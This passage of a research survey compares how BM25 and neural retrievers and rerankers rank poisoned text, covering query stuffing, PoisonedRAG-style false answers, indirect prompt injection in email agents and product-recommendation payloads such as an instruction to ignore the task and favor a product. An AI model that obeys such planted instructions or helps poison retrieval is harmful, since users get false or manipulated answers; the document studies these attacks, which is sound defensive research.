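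The GASLITE paper also tested plain query injection, which it calls "stuffing", as a baseline for GASLITE. It paired each of 50 MS MARCO queries with an unrelated toxic statement. None of the statements reached any model's top ten on its own. It then added the query once after the statement and ranked the combined text against the whole collection.

| Dual encoder | In the top ten | Ranked first |
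|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 96.1% | 58.8% |
| Arctic | 90.2% | 84.3% |
| E5 | 58.8% | 27.5% |
| Contriever-MS | 58.8% | 13.7% |
| GTR-T5 | 56.9% | 29.4% |
| mMPNet | 45.1% | 11.8% |
| MiniLM | 33.3% | 9.8% |
| aMPNet | 33.3% | 5.9% |
| ANCE | 30.6% | 6.1% |

The paper sums this up as an average of more than 30% in the top ten, but 30.6% is the figure for the most resistant model. The mean of the nine is 56%. (The MiniLM here is a dual encoder, unlike the cross-encoder of the same name in Tamber and Lin's test.)

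One copy of the query most likely achieves much more here than in Tamber and Lin's experiment because the carrier text is shorter. Two of the toxic statements that Ben-Tov and Sharif print have 12 and 20 words, while an average MS MARCO passage has 58. When a seven-word query is added to either statement, it makes up between a quarter and three-eighths of the combined text, roughly the share that three copies have in a passage of normal length. This explanation is an inference that neither study tested directly, and the studies also differ in the position of the query, the cutoff (top ten instead of top five) and the exact versions of the models.

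Ben-Tov and Sharif also report similarity scores, which confirm that one copy of the query has a large effect on a dual encoder. For MiniLM, the average cosine similarity between query and text (1 means that the vectors point the same way) rose from 0.016 to 0.618, but two-thirds of the texts still missed the top ten.

The two studies differ on whether repeating the query helps. Tamber and Lin found that every additional copy helped, at least up to three. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that filling about 100 tokens with copies of the same query did worse than a single copy, though they give no figures. Both results can be true, because one copy already dominates a short carrier text, and ten or more may produce text that resembles neither a question nor an answer.

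Contriever's results again suggest that training data matters a lot. Contriever, the only one of the nine models not trained on MS MARCO, ranked 96.1% of the texts in its top ten. Contriever-MS, the version trained on MS MARCO, ranked 58.8% of them in its top ten.

Most of these models are several years old. The October 2025 version of the paper adds three newer ones, and one of them, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, did worst of all twelve. This model, which is built on a language model, put 100% of the query-carrying texts in its top ten and 98% first. The plain query slightly outperformed GASLITE on this model, where GASLITE came first for 96%. Stella, a 1.5-billion-parameter model also built on a large language model, put 80% in the top ten and 38% first. GTE-ModernBERT put 47% in the top ten and 16% first.

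Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), however, found in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* that LLM-based retrievers resist planted passages better than older BERT-type models do. The passages they tested were optimized strings, like GASLITE's, and the Qwen3 result suggests that resistance to those may not extend to a plainly pasted query.

### Why attacks on AI answers start with the question

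In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes its answer from passages that a retriever has found. An attacker who wants to change that answer must get a text into the few passages the model reads, often the top five, but the text does not have to rank first. The text must also change the answer once the model reads it.

A planted text must be retrieved and must also lead the system to give the attacker's chosen answer, and these two requirements can conflict. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an extreme case, a planted text containing only the question. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned such texts every time, but the system gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time because the text contains no answer to copy.

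They solve this by splitting the text in two. One part carries a false answer, such as a short invented news item in which Tim Cook becomes head of OpenAI. The other part exists only to get the text retrieved, and if the attacker has no access to the retriever, they use the question itself. They reason that nothing is more similar to a question than the same question, and that repeating it in front of the false answer doesn't spoil the answer.

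They planted five such texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages. With the Contriever retriever, adding the question had the following effect:

| Collection | Planted texts retrieved, without the question | With the question | Attacker's answer given, without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 96% | 69% | 97% |
| MS MARCO | 36% | 89% | 57% | 91% |
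| HotpotQA | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

These rates are much higher than Tamber and Lin's, mainly because an invented answer to the question is already on topic and uses the right names. On HotpotQA, the question did not even have to be added. Contriever is an unusually easy target, but that matters less, since Zou and colleagues got the same 96% on Natural Questions with ANCE, the model that put only 30.6% of Ben-Tov and Sharif's toxic statements in its top ten. PoisonedRAG therefore shows that adding the question makes on-topic falsehoods easier to retrieve, but it is weak evidence about unrelated text.

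Chang and colleagues study indirect prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions meant for the language model that reads it. These instructions usually have nothing to do with the user's question, and in tests on 11 collections, a text that contained only instructions never reached the top five. Much of the earlier research had skipped this problem by assuming that the model had already been given the malicious text. Chang and colleagues, like Zou and colleagues, divide the text into a part that gets it retrieved and a part that does the damage.

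Their own method replaces the question with a short string that a search algorithm finds by querying the embedding model thousands of times. The near-perfect retrieval rates in the abstract are for these tuned strings. Plain prepending is the baseline, which they say in the introduction "barely" succeeds.

The paper itself reports stronger results for prepending the query. In one test, an AI agent answered ten questions by searching an employee's emails from the Enron archive, to which the researchers had added one malicious message. With the question prepended, the message reached the top five every time in four of the five attack scenarios. The researchers also repeated the PoisonedRAG setup with a single false text per question. Prepending the question raised the share of queries for which that text reached the top five from 56% to 99% on Natural Questions and from 46% to 97% on MS MARCO.

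Prepending did poorly on ArguAna, where the malicious text reached the top five for only about 20% of queries. ArguAna's queries are whole arguments that average 193 words, and the comparison used short prefixes, so the attacker was probably inserting only part of each query.

### When the attacker doesn't know the exact query

All the high success rates for plain queries assume that the attacker knows what the user will type. Keyword injection requires slightly less knowledge, since the attacker needs the right content words but not the phrasing, but it is less effective.

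Ben-Tov and Sharif assumed an attacker who knows much less. This attacker knows only the subject people will search for, such as Harry Potter or mortgages, and has a sample of half the real queries on it. The researchers filled ten passages with queries from the sample. On average, at least one of the ten appeared in the top ten for about 1% of the remaining queries. When they instead aimed 100 passages at MS MARCO queries in general, the rate was zero for seven of the nine models, 0.4% for Contriever and 8.0% for Arctic.

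The email experiment shows a milder version of the same weakness. AI agents often reword a user's question before they search, so the pasted text no longer matches what the retriever receives. In the fifth scenario, the payload was a self-copying phishing message that bore little resemblance to the question. The malicious email reached the top five only 56% of the time with GPT-4o as the agent and 63% with GPT-4o-mini.

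## Can off-topic text ride on a relevant document?

In off-topic injection, an attacker adds a message to a document that already ranks well, and only has to keep the document from falling far in the ranking. Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024) measured this drop in *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search* and found that, in neural models, it depends heavily on where in the document the message is placed.

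### What an unrelated span costs

Parry and colleagues used the 43 queries of the 2019 TREC set and the top 100 passages that BM25 retrieved for each. They replaced a passage with an altered version, reranked the list and recorded how many places the passage moved. They tested BM25, ColBERT, monoT5 and the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO. The unrelated spans of text came from other queries' passages.

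The researchers inserted each span before, in the middle of, or after the passage. In a separate test, they used a sentence-embedding model to find the sentence in the passage most similar to the query, then put the span directly before or after that sentence. The table gives the mean rank shift, where a positive number means the passage fell in the ranking.

| Position of the unrelated span | BM25 | ColBERT | monoT5 | Contriever |
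|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the passage | 18.1 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| Middle | 18.1 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| End | 18.1 | −0.3 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Just before the most query-like sentence | 18.1 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| Just after the most query-like sentence | 18.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.8 |

BM25 ignores word order, so the off-topic span lowers the document's rank by 18 places wherever it appears. All three neural models penalize the span less, and least when it is at the end, where ColBERT's average shift is practically zero.

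An average near zero can hide many rises and falls. Parry and colleagues also report a preference score, which is the share of cases where the model scores the original higher minus the share where it scores the altered version higher. If ties are negligible, ColBERT scored the version with unrelated text at the end higher in about 45% of cases, monoT5 in 35% and Contriever in 32%. BM25 did so in about 1% of cases, presumably because the span happened to contain query words.

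In the neural models, how far added text raises a document depends on what the text is about. Spans from passages that answer the query (grades 2 and 3) raised a document by 12 to 18 places in these models, depending on model and position, and by 5 under BM25. More worryingly, spans from passages graded 0 or 1 for the same query, which don't answer it, still raised documents by roughly 6 to 9 places in the neural models, but by less than one under BM25. A message that touches on the searcher's subject can therefore raise a document without answering the query.

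ColBERT counts only the best match for each query token, which helps explain why it penalized unrelated text least. Suppose that adding text *u* to document *d* left the vectors of the original tokens unchanged. Then for every query token *i*,

$$\max_{j\in d\cup u}E_{q_i}\cdot E_j^{\top}\;\ge\;\max_{j\in d}E_{q_i}\cdot E_j^{\top}$$

and the total score could not fall. Edy, Conti and Macé (2026), in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, point out that this holds strictly when text is appended in a causal model, where a token's vector depends only on the text up to that token. ColBERT reads in both directions, so added words can still lower its score.

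Edy and colleagues studied a pool of 56,718 passages and found that harm to the rankings of a causal model that scores this way rose steadily with passage length. In two bidirectional models, only exceptionally long passages did disproportionate harm. The study used natural differences in length and did not insert any text, so its results support this explanation only indirectly.

### Promotions written to fit the page

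An advertiser would want to insert their own message, so Parry and colleagues also tested promotional sentences for Finlandia vodka, Honda motorcycles, the MacBook, Russia and the Czech Republic. The fixed sentences came from Wikipedia edits that editors had rejected as promotional. One calls Finlandia a "prestigious, reputable and great tasting brand".

For comparison, two language models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5, wrote a new promotional sentence for each passage. They received the passage and the item's name but not the query. The table again gives the mean rank shift.

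| Sentence | Position | BM25 | ColBERT | monoT5 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Start | 17.0 | 9.6 | 12.9 | 12.3 |
| By Llama 2 | Start | 12.3 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| By GPT-3.5 | Start | 10.5 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Fixed | End | 17.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| By Llama 2 | End | 12.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| By GPT-3.5 | End | 10.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

In monoT5's rankings, a tailored sentence at the end of a passage lowered the passage by fewer than two places, compared with 4.6 for a fixed sentence. Position mattered more than wording. Moving the fixed sentence from the start to the end reduced the drop by 8.3 places, while replacing it at the start with GPT-3.5's tailored version reduced the drop by only 4.2. For ColBERT, tailoring the sentence at the start made almost no difference.

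Tailoring also helped under BM25, by 6.5 places with GPT-3.5. The tailored sentences reuse words from the passage, and some of those words are in the query, so part of the benefit comes from ordinary word overlap and does not depend on neural networks.

A fall of 17 places for one sentence seems large, given that a 17-word sentence lowers BM25's score for a query word by only about a tenth. Presumably many scores in BM25's top 100 are so close together that a small loss lets many other documents move ahead. Rank shifts depend on this spacing as well as on how strongly a model reacts to the text.

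The quality of the tailored sentences varied widely. A passage about the Isle of Man got a plausible line about exploring the island by motorcycle. A passage on high blood pressure got a fluent but dangerous one suggesting vodka as a way to relax. Others were absurd, such as the claim that Finlandia helps cooks "create the perfect plastic bag" for sous vide. Parry and colleagues print good and bad examples but don't count how often the promotion made sense. Tamber and Lin object that such rewriting dilutes the message, because it often invents a superficial link to the passage.

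### Attention bleed-through

Parry and colleagues propose a mechanism for the position effect, which they call attention bleed-through. Attention is the part of a transformer (the type of network behind all these neural models) that lets the model use surrounding words when it computes the representation of each word. Their idea is that the positive effect of a relevant sentence spreads, or bleeds, onto the text that follows. If *r* is the more relevant text, *u* the less relevant one and ⊕ means joining them in that order, the hypothesis predicts

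$$S(q,\,r\oplus u)>S(q,\,u\oplus r)$$

The same two pieces of text should score higher when the relevant one comes first. The rank shifts fit this prediction well, but Parry and colleagues inferred the mechanism from those shifts rather than observing it inside the models, for instance by tracing attention from one sentence to another.

Their most direct evidence comes from placing the unrelated span on either side of the most query-like sentence. Moving the span from just before that sentence to just after it reduced the drop in rank by 3.7 to 4.7 places. But the passages average only 3.5 sentences, so one sentence is a considerable distance, and when the query-like sentence comes first, "just before" it is the start of the passage. A general preference for early text would produce much the same pattern. It would also explain why, with monoT5 and Contriever, the span lowered the passage's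 rank least at the very end and not right beside the query-like sentence, where one might expect the strongest bleed-through.

Embedding models favor the beginning of a document even when there is no query. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted placeholder text (Lorem ipsum) into documents and compared each document's vector before and after. In models that encode word positions as BERT does, an insertion equal to 20% of the document lowered the cosine similarity to 0.885 when placed at the start and to 0.963 when placed at the end. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar bias in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On one dataset, the vector of the full text had a similarity of 0.87 with the vector of its beginning, 0.75 with the middle and 0.73 with the end.

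Without a query, no sentence is more relevant than another, so relevance can't bleed between sentences in Parry and colleagues' sense. In dual encoders such as Contriever, a bias toward the start of a passage may explain most of the position effect. MonoT5, a cross-encoder, doesn't compress the passage into a separate vector, so this evidence doesn't show whether the same is true of cross-encoders.

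### Outranking the clean original

Parry and colleagues averaged their results over all 100 candidates, many of them ranked far from the top. The average shows how sensitive a model is to unrelated text, but not whether a passage containing such text can stay high enough in the ranking for people to see it. Tamber and Lin tested this directly by taking the passage each model ranked first, adding a random sentence from elsewhere in MS MARCO, and ranking the altered copy alongside the original.

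R@1 is therefore the share of cases in which the altered copy beat the original. The table gives R@1 in percent, with R@5 in brackets.

| Model | Type | One sentence, start | One sentence, middle | One sentence, end | Two sentences, start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | Dual encoder | 2.5 (34.2) | 4.3 (48.9) | 6.8 (59.6) | 0.8 (16.1) |
| BGE-large | Dual encoder | 8.7 (56.3) | 9.1 (68.9) | 10.7 (76.3) | 3.5 (34.6) |
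| E5-sup | Dual encoder | 9.9 (66.4) | 12.4 (73.6) | 23.1 (83.7) | 3.1 (39.2) |
| E5-unsup | Dual encoder | 3.5 (33.2) | 13.2 (59.4) | 15.9 (53.8) | 2.7 (21.9) |
| Arctic-base | Dual encoder | 8.9 (56.1) | 12.2 (77.7) | 14.0 (83.9) | 2.5 (32.2) |
| MiniLM | Cross-encoder | 0.4 (62.5) | 4.9 (84.1) | 6.8 (92.6) | 0.2 (42.9) |
| MonoT5-base | Cross-encoder | 0.4 (57.3) | 4.7 (84.7) | 16.7 (96.9) | 0.4 (34.8) |
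| MonoT5-large | Cross-encoder | 0.0 (42.1) | 2.3 (77.1) | 1.4 (88.0) | 0.0 (29.1) |
| RankT5-base | Cross-encoder | 7.2 (74.4) | 4.9 (85.4) | 14.2 (97.3) | 3.1 (55.9) |

MonoT5-base kept the altered copy in its top five in 57.3% of cases when the sentence was at the start, 84.7% when it was in the middle and 96.9% when it was at the end. R@5 rose from start to middle to end in eight of the nine models, which matches the pattern Parry and colleagues found.

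Models ranked the altered copy above the original much less often. MonoT5-base did so in 0.4%, 4.7% and 16.7% of cases, and the highest figure for any model was E5-sup's 23.1%. Tamber and Lin write that retrievers and rerankers "frequently" rank such passages above their clean counterparts. That is fair for E5-sup with the sentence at the end, but not for the three cross-encoders that almost never did so with the sentence at the start.

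Adding a second unrelated sentence at the start lowered R@5 in every model, for example from 34.2% to 16.1% in BGE-base, so the models do penalize passages more when they contain more unrelated text. But RankT5-base still put more than half of these passages in its top five, even though roughly a third of a typical passage was unrelated text.

Supervised training seems to increase this tolerance. E5-sup had a higher R@5 than E5-unsup at every position, and Tamber and Lin suggest that noisy training data may teach a model to overlook stray sentences. However, E5-unsup was easier to fool with a single copy of the query in an unrelated passage. If training caused both differences, it can make a model more resistant to query injection but more vulnerable to off-topic text in relevant documents.

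In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) later ran a broader version of the test. They inserted unrelated sentences into every passage that human assessors had given grade 3, and counted any increase in the score. In half the cases, a language model worked the sentence into the text. A retriever built on E5 scored the altered passage higher 31.2% of the time, and a reranker built on Qwen3-0.6B did so 21.1% of the time.

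These rates are higher than most of the R@1 figures above. One likely reason is that the passage a model ranks first is often there partly because its wording happens to score well with that model, so almost any change will lower its score. Passages chosen by human grade don't have this disadvantage.

The 2026 study also tested a reward model, which grades chatbot answers. Adding an unrelated sentence to a good answer raised its score in only 2.3% of cases. The comparison with the search models is loose because the texts and training data differ, but it suggests that neural scoring doesn't have to be this tolerant of stray text.

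### Machine-written passages and hateful sentences

An attacker who can't find a suitable passage can have a language model write one. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write perfectly relevant passages of about 50, 100 and 200 words for each query, then added a random sentence at the start. With the 100-word passages, R@1 was 35.5% for monoT5-base and 54.2% for RankT5-base, compared with 0.4% and 7.2% for passages from the collection.

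Tamber and Lin think that coherent, complete text explains this. But the R@1 figures aren't directly comparable, because a passage from the collection has to outrank its own clean original, while a newly written passage apparently has no clean version to outrank. R@5 is a fairer comparison, and it shows a smaller advantage. R@5 rose from 57.3% to 74.4% for monoT5-base and from 74.4% to 84.1% for RankT5-base. With 50-word passages, Arctic-base showed no gain, and R@5 for E5-unsup fell from 33.2% to 26.0%.

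The absolute figures are still a concern. Depending on the reranker, between a quarter and a half of the 100-word passages ranked above every real candidate even though they opened with an irrelevant sentence.

Tamber and Lin also tested whether the content of the unrelated sentence matters. They compared random sentences with hateful ones of matched length from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written toxic statements about minority groups. R@5 was higher with the hateful sentences in all nine models. The gap was under one percentage point for MiniLM (68.9% against 68.0%) and about nine for BGE-large (79.4% against 70.1%). Tamber and Lin don't explain why the hateful sentences did better. The lack of a penalty is easier to explain, since these models learned to match passages to queries, and that task doesn't teach them to rank hate speech lower.

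### When is a high rank an error?

A passage with an unrelated sentence still answers the query, so a place in the top five isn't automatically a mistake. Tamber and colleagues (2026) take a strict view, calling irrelevant text in a retrieved passage "unwanted by definition". Parry and colleagues appeal to the retrieval axioms, under which a document that gets longer without becoming more useful should score lower. But Fang and colleagues' condition for adding non-query words requires only that the score not rise, so a model whose score stays the same when the unrelated sentence is added would satisfy it.

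The TREC grades also support this, since a passage with extraneous information can still receive grade 2, which counts as relevant. If only three passages in a collection explain how long cats sleep, and one of them also advertises vans, that passage still belongs in the top five, above everything that doesn't answer the question. MonoT5-base's R@5 of 96.9% is therefore not an error rate, because Tamber and Lin don't report how many of the passages ranked below the altered copy were better answers.

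R@1 is much stronger evidence, because hardly any searcher would prefer the altered copy to the original, which contains the same answer without the distraction. By this measure, one added sentence caused a clear error in 0% to 23% of cases, depending on the model and the sentence's position.

Too large a penalty is also an error. If one sentence makes a passage that answers the question drop 17 places, the passage may rank below many that don't answer it.

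Relevance is the wrong test for hateful, false or fraudulent messages, because a search engine can be wrong to show a passage even when the ranking model correctly scores it as relevant. For these messages, R@5 is best understood as a measure of exposure, meaning how often the message would appear where people are likely to read it.

### From search results to a generated answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, the added text may be a payload for the language model that writes the answer. Chang and colleagues found that text containing only instructions is hardly ever retrieved. It has a better chance when attached to a relevant page. Much of the research on manipulating AI product recommendations skipped retrieval and gave the altered page directly to the model. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested whether the page would reach the model.

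The researchers used Amazon product listings and 200 shopping queries for each of two retrievers, BM25 and the dual encoder BGE-large. The retriever passed ten products to a reranker, which passed its top five to a language model that recommended three. Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, was used for reranking and recommending. They added payloads to products that the reranker had placed tenth. Without the payloads, these products would not have reached the recommending model.

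Some of these payloads are plain off-topic injections, and others mix in elements of query injection. One is a fixed instruction to ignore the task and favor the product. Three methods (CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP) use a language model to write and refine persuasive text. CORE-reason's text typically repeats the shopper's query several times. Three others use the model's gradients to tune strings of tokens. The table gives the percentage of altered products that passed each stage, first with BM25 and then with BGE-large as the retriever.

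| Payload | Retrieved (top ten) | Passed on by the reranker (top five) | Recommended (top three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 50.5 / 68.0 | 15.5 / 25.5 | 12.0 / 17.5 |
| CORE-review | 89.5 / 95.0 | 61.0 / 61.5 | 46.5 / 47.0 |
| CORE-reason | 91.0 / 98.5 | 62.5 / 72.5 | 48.0 / 59.0 |
| TAP | 89.5 / 87.0 | 40.5 / 45.5 | 39.5 / 41.0 |
| Tuned strings (range of three) | 66.5–78.0 / 75.5–79.5 | 1.0–4.0 / 3.5–6.5 | 0.5–2.5 / 1.0–1.5 |

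On average, about a fifth of the altered products dropped out at retrieval. The fixed instruction was affected most. When the researchers skipped retrieval and kept the product tenth on the reranker's input list, the model recommended it in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 12% to 17.5% in the full pipeline. Yin and colleagues explain that the instruction dilutes the page's match with the query, as off-topic text ordinarily does.

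But lost retrievals can't be the whole explanation. Of the products with the fixed instruction that BM25 retrieved, only about 31% reached the reranker's top five, compared with 65% when retrieval was skipped. The reranker's position bias probably accounts for much of the difference. Yin and colleagues found that the reranker ranks payloads higher when they are near the end of its input list, and the test that skipped retrieval always put the altered product last.

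CORE-reason was the only method that clearly did better in the full pipeline than in the shortcut test. Its recommendation rate rose from 44.5% to 48.0% under BM25 and from 54.5% to 59.0% under BGE-large. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the repeated query, which improves retrieval. It is the clearest case here of query injection offsetting the disadvantage of added text.

The choice of retriever mattered little. The columns don't compare the retrievers directly because the two query sets differ, but 55 queries appear in both. On those, the researchers found a consistent difference only for CORE-reason, which BGE-large placed about two ranks higher than BM25 did. So although BM25 penalized unrelated text heavily in the reranking tests, it had no clear advantage as the first stage of this pipeline.

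TAP did markedly worse with products that human annotators had labeled irrelevant to the query, while the two CORE methods worked about equally well across all relevance labels.

All these rates come from one model, which the researchers chose partly because it is known to be vulnerable. The listings contained only titles and bullet points. A real shop can also use ratings, reviews and sales history, which are harder for a seller to fake, so Yin and colleagues think their figures may overstate how well such payloads would work there.

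## Are neural models fooled more than BM25?

Whether neural models are fooled more than BM25 depends on the kind of injection. BM25 is probably at least as easy to fool when someone pastes the query into an unrelated page. But when someone adds unrelated text to a relevant page, BM25 penalizes the page much more heavily than neural models do. Few experiments run the same test on both, and most of those use something slightly different from plain query or off-topic injection.

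### Scoring the same pair with every model

MacAvaney and colleagues built ABNIRML, short for "Analyzing the Behavior of Neural IR Models", to compare rankers of all types on identical material. A journal version followed in 2022, but the figures here come from the 2020 preprint. In the tests that alter text, every model scores the changed and the original version of a document for the same query, and each pair counts as +1, −1 or 0:

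$$\text{eff}(q,d_1,d_2)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } R(q,d_1)-R(q,d_2)>\delta\\ -1 & \text{if } R(q,d_1)-R(q,d_2)<-\delta\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*R* is the model's score, *d*<sub>1</sub> the changed document, *d*<sub>2</sub> the original and *δ* a threshold. A test's result is the average over all pairs, so it lies between −1 and +1. If a model scores the changed version clearly higher in 50 of 100 pairs, clearly lower in 20 and about the same in 30, the result is +0.30.

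The threshold is needed because models score on different scales and a tiny change in score seldom alters a ranking. MacAvaney and colleagues set it for each model at the median score gap between neighboring results in the top ten. A change larger than that should be enough to swap two neighbors about half the time.

The average can mislead because it counts how often a model scores the changed version higher, not by how much, so two models with the same average may move a document by very different distances in the ranking. An average near zero can also come from a model that scores the changed version higher about as often as the original, even if it rarely scores them the same. EPIC, a BERT-based model designed for speed, got +0.08 on one test because it scored the changed version clearly higher in 1,321 of 2,501 pairs and the original clearly higher in 1,129.

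The table gives the results that concern injection. BERT here is a cross-encoder, and T5 is the monoT5 reranker. The documents are the passages that assessors graded for the 43 TREC 2019 queries, and "relevant" means grade 2 or 3.

| Comparison | BM25 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone, instead of the document (all documents) | +0.99 | +0.98 | +0.67 |
| Query alone, instead of a relevant document | +0.99 | +0.96 | +0.27 |
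| Machine-written queries added at the end (all documents) | +0.33 | −0.22 | −0.47 |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the end of a relevant document | −0.18 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Words of the document shuffled (all documents) | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.72 |
| Higher term frequency, same relevance grade | +0.88 | +0.41 | +0.40 |

### Pasting in the query

ABNIRML's closest test to query injection replaces the document with the query alone. BM25 and BERT almost always scored the query above the document. T5 did so less consistently, especially when the document had answered the query, but its result of +0.27 in that case means it still scored the query higher more often than the reverse. MacAvaney and colleagues note that favoring an exact match can be right, for instance when people type the name of a site they want to visit. But it is plainly wrong for a question like "how long do cats sleep".

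This is query injection without a carrier text, so BERT's +0.98 doesn't measure how much a carrier such as an advert for vans would lower the score. The earlier results suggest it would lower the score considerably, since adding one copy of the query to a random web passage put that passage in a cross-encoder's top five in only 9% to 37% of cases.

Term frequency also affects BM25's rankings more than BERT's or T5's. MacAvaney and colleagues paired unaltered passages with the same relevance grade, where one contained at least one query word more often than the other and none less often. BM25 strongly favored the passage with more query words (+0.88), while BERT and T5 favored it about half as strongly.

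They also ran the reverse comparison, pairing passages that contain the query words equally often but have different relevance grades. BM25 scored −0.03, meaning it could not tell which passage was more relevant, while BERT scored +0.34 and T5 +0.41. This is probably the best argument that neural models resist stuffing better. Once an advertiser matches a good page's query-word counts, BM25 can separate the two pages only by document length, whereas a neural model can still detect some of the difference in content.

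The test with machine-written queries gave a similar result. A program called DocT5Query writes questions that a document might answer, and search engineers append them to the document to help BM25 find it. Adding these questions raised BM25's scores but more often lowered those of BERT and T5. This differs from query injection because the questions needn't match what the searcher typed, but it suggests that adding likely queries to an intact page can help under BM25 and hurt under a neural reranker.

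The most detailed experiments on query injection leave out BM25. In the January 2025 version of their paper, Tamber and Lin remark that promoting a passage this way in sparse retrieval (the word-matching family that includes BM25) is "likely a trivial task". They did not measure this, but the BM25 formula supports their prediction, since pasting in the query once brings an unrelated passage close to the score of a relevant one. Without BM25 results for comparison, readers who see the high success rates against neural models can easily conclude that only neural models have this weakness.

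In November 2026, Sung, Zhou and colleagues directly compared neural models with BM25 in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They used two small collections, SciFact and NFCorpus, with 623 queries in total. For each query, they added five documents that contained the full query followed by an unrelated instruction to a language model, such as an order to translate or reverse some text.

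They tested BM25, BGE-small (a dual encoder with 33 million parameters), latent semantic analysis (LSA), and a hybrid of BM25 and LSA. LSA is an older method that builds vectors from the words that tend to occur together, without a neural network. In the table, "exposure" is the share of queries for which at least one planted document reached the top ten.

| Retriever | SciFact, NDCG@10 before and after | SciFact, exposure | NFCorpus, NDCG@10 before and after | NFCorpus, exposure |
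|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.662 → 0.255 (−61%) | 100% | 0.308 → 0.181 (−41%) | 87.6% |
| LSA | 0.295 → 0.119 (−60%) | 100% | 0.221 → 0.131 (−41%) | 82.4% |
| BM25 and LSA | 0.465 → 0.183 (−61%) | 100% | 0.267 → 0.160 (−40%) | 91.0% |
| BGE-small | 0.713 → 0.271 (−62%) | 100% | 0.345 → 0.205 (−41%) | 98.8% |

The four methods lost almost exactly the same share of their ranking quality. On SciFact, this is largely a ceiling effect. If planted documents take the first five places, a relevant document that was first drops to sixth, where it earns only 36% of its former credit under NDCG. A loss of about 60% is therefore roughly what we would expect for any retriever that ranks the planted documents above the relevant ones nearly every time. Because all four retrievers did so, the SciFact results can't show which is weakest.

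Differences are easier to see on NFCorpus, where BM25 let through somewhat fewer planted documents than BGE-small. This is probably because NFCorpus queries have a median of only two content words, and genuine documents can repeat two words often enough to outscore a pasted copy of the query.

Sung and colleagues also planted documents containing only the query. BGE-small's NDCG on NFCorpus then fell further, to 0.137, while BM25's barely changed, at about 0.177. So the unrelated instruction had partly protected the dual encoder by diluting the query, but had made hardly any difference to BM25. This fits the MS MARCO results, where a single copy of the query barely helped a web passage of normal length.

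In a harsher condition, Sung and colleagues planted the documents for all queries at once, so that planted text made up 22% of SciFact and 31% of NFCorpus. LSA's top ten on NFCorpus then contained 7.2 planted documents on average, compared with 5.5 for BM25. Each query had only five planted documents of its own, so at least two of LSA's 7.2 must have targeted other queries. A method that matches by meaning can evidently retrieve planted text written for other queries. They did not run BGE-small in this condition, so it is unclear whether modern dual encoders share the problem.

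Both collections are tiny compared with the web, and SciFact's queries are claims, which seem to be unusually easy to exploit, so the exposure rates shouldn't be applied to web search. The experiment does show that BM25 offered no meaningful protection when the attacker knew the full query.

Another result seems more favorable to BM25. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted five documents per question, each beginning with the question followed by a confident false answer. An optimization program with access to the reranker then altered about 1% of the text. The system gave the false answer to 48.6% of Natural Questions queries with BM25 as the retriever, compared with 72.2% with Contriever. The gap was smaller on MS MARCO (44.4% vs. 53.0%) and HotpotQA (67.6% vs. 72.8%).

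These rates are weak evidence about plain injection. The planted text was on topic and optimized, and the researchers measured success only after a reranker had cut 100 candidates to five and a language model had written an answer. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to BM25's reliance on word matching, which they say makes it less sensitive to the coherent prose their method produces. But every planted document contained the whole question, so BM25 probably retrieved most of them. The retriever also selects the genuine passages that compete with the planted text for the five places, and BM25 may have selected stronger ones.

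### Attaching unrelated text

At first glance, ABNIRML suggests that off-topic injection fools neural models more than BM25. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the end of a relevant document lowered BM25's score more often than it raised it (−0.18), but did the opposite for BERT (+0.13) and T5 (+0.27). MacAvaney and colleagues warn that site owners could exploit this by padding their pages with irrelevant content.

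The BM25 penalty looks oddly small compared with the 18-place drop in the experiments by Parry and colleagues. They also report a preference score adapted from ABNIRML, but with the opposite sign. The table reverses that sign, so positive numbers again mean that the model prefers the changed document. In every row, the added text is at the end.

| Study | Source of the added text | BM25 | monoT5 |
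|---|---|---|---|
| MacAvaney and colleagues | Passages graded 0 | −0.03 | +0.43 |
| Parry and colleagues | Passages graded 0 or 1 for the same query | −0.20 | +0.43 |
| Parry and colleagues | Passages judged for other queries | −0.97 | −0.30 |

The figures for MacAvaney and colleagues cover all documents, relevant or not, because Parry and colleagues don't separate the two.

Most of the disagreement comes from the source of the added text. Assessors give a grade of 0 for a particular query, so the sentences in ABNIRML presumably came from passages judged for the same query. Assessors mostly see passages that some search system has retrieved, so even the useless ones tend to share words and subject matter with the query. A sentence about how dogs sleep doesn't answer the cat question, but it raises the BM25 score because it contains "sleep". A sentence about vans usually adds length without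 matching any of the query's words.

The threshold explains some of the remaining difference. Parry and colleagues set it to zero because the earlier work had found the score insensitive to it, so any drop in a document's score counts in full, however small. BM25's score must fall slightly whenever added text contains no query words, which almost guarantees a result near −1. ABNIRML's threshold would ignore many of those small drops, even though they can move a document down many places in the ranking.

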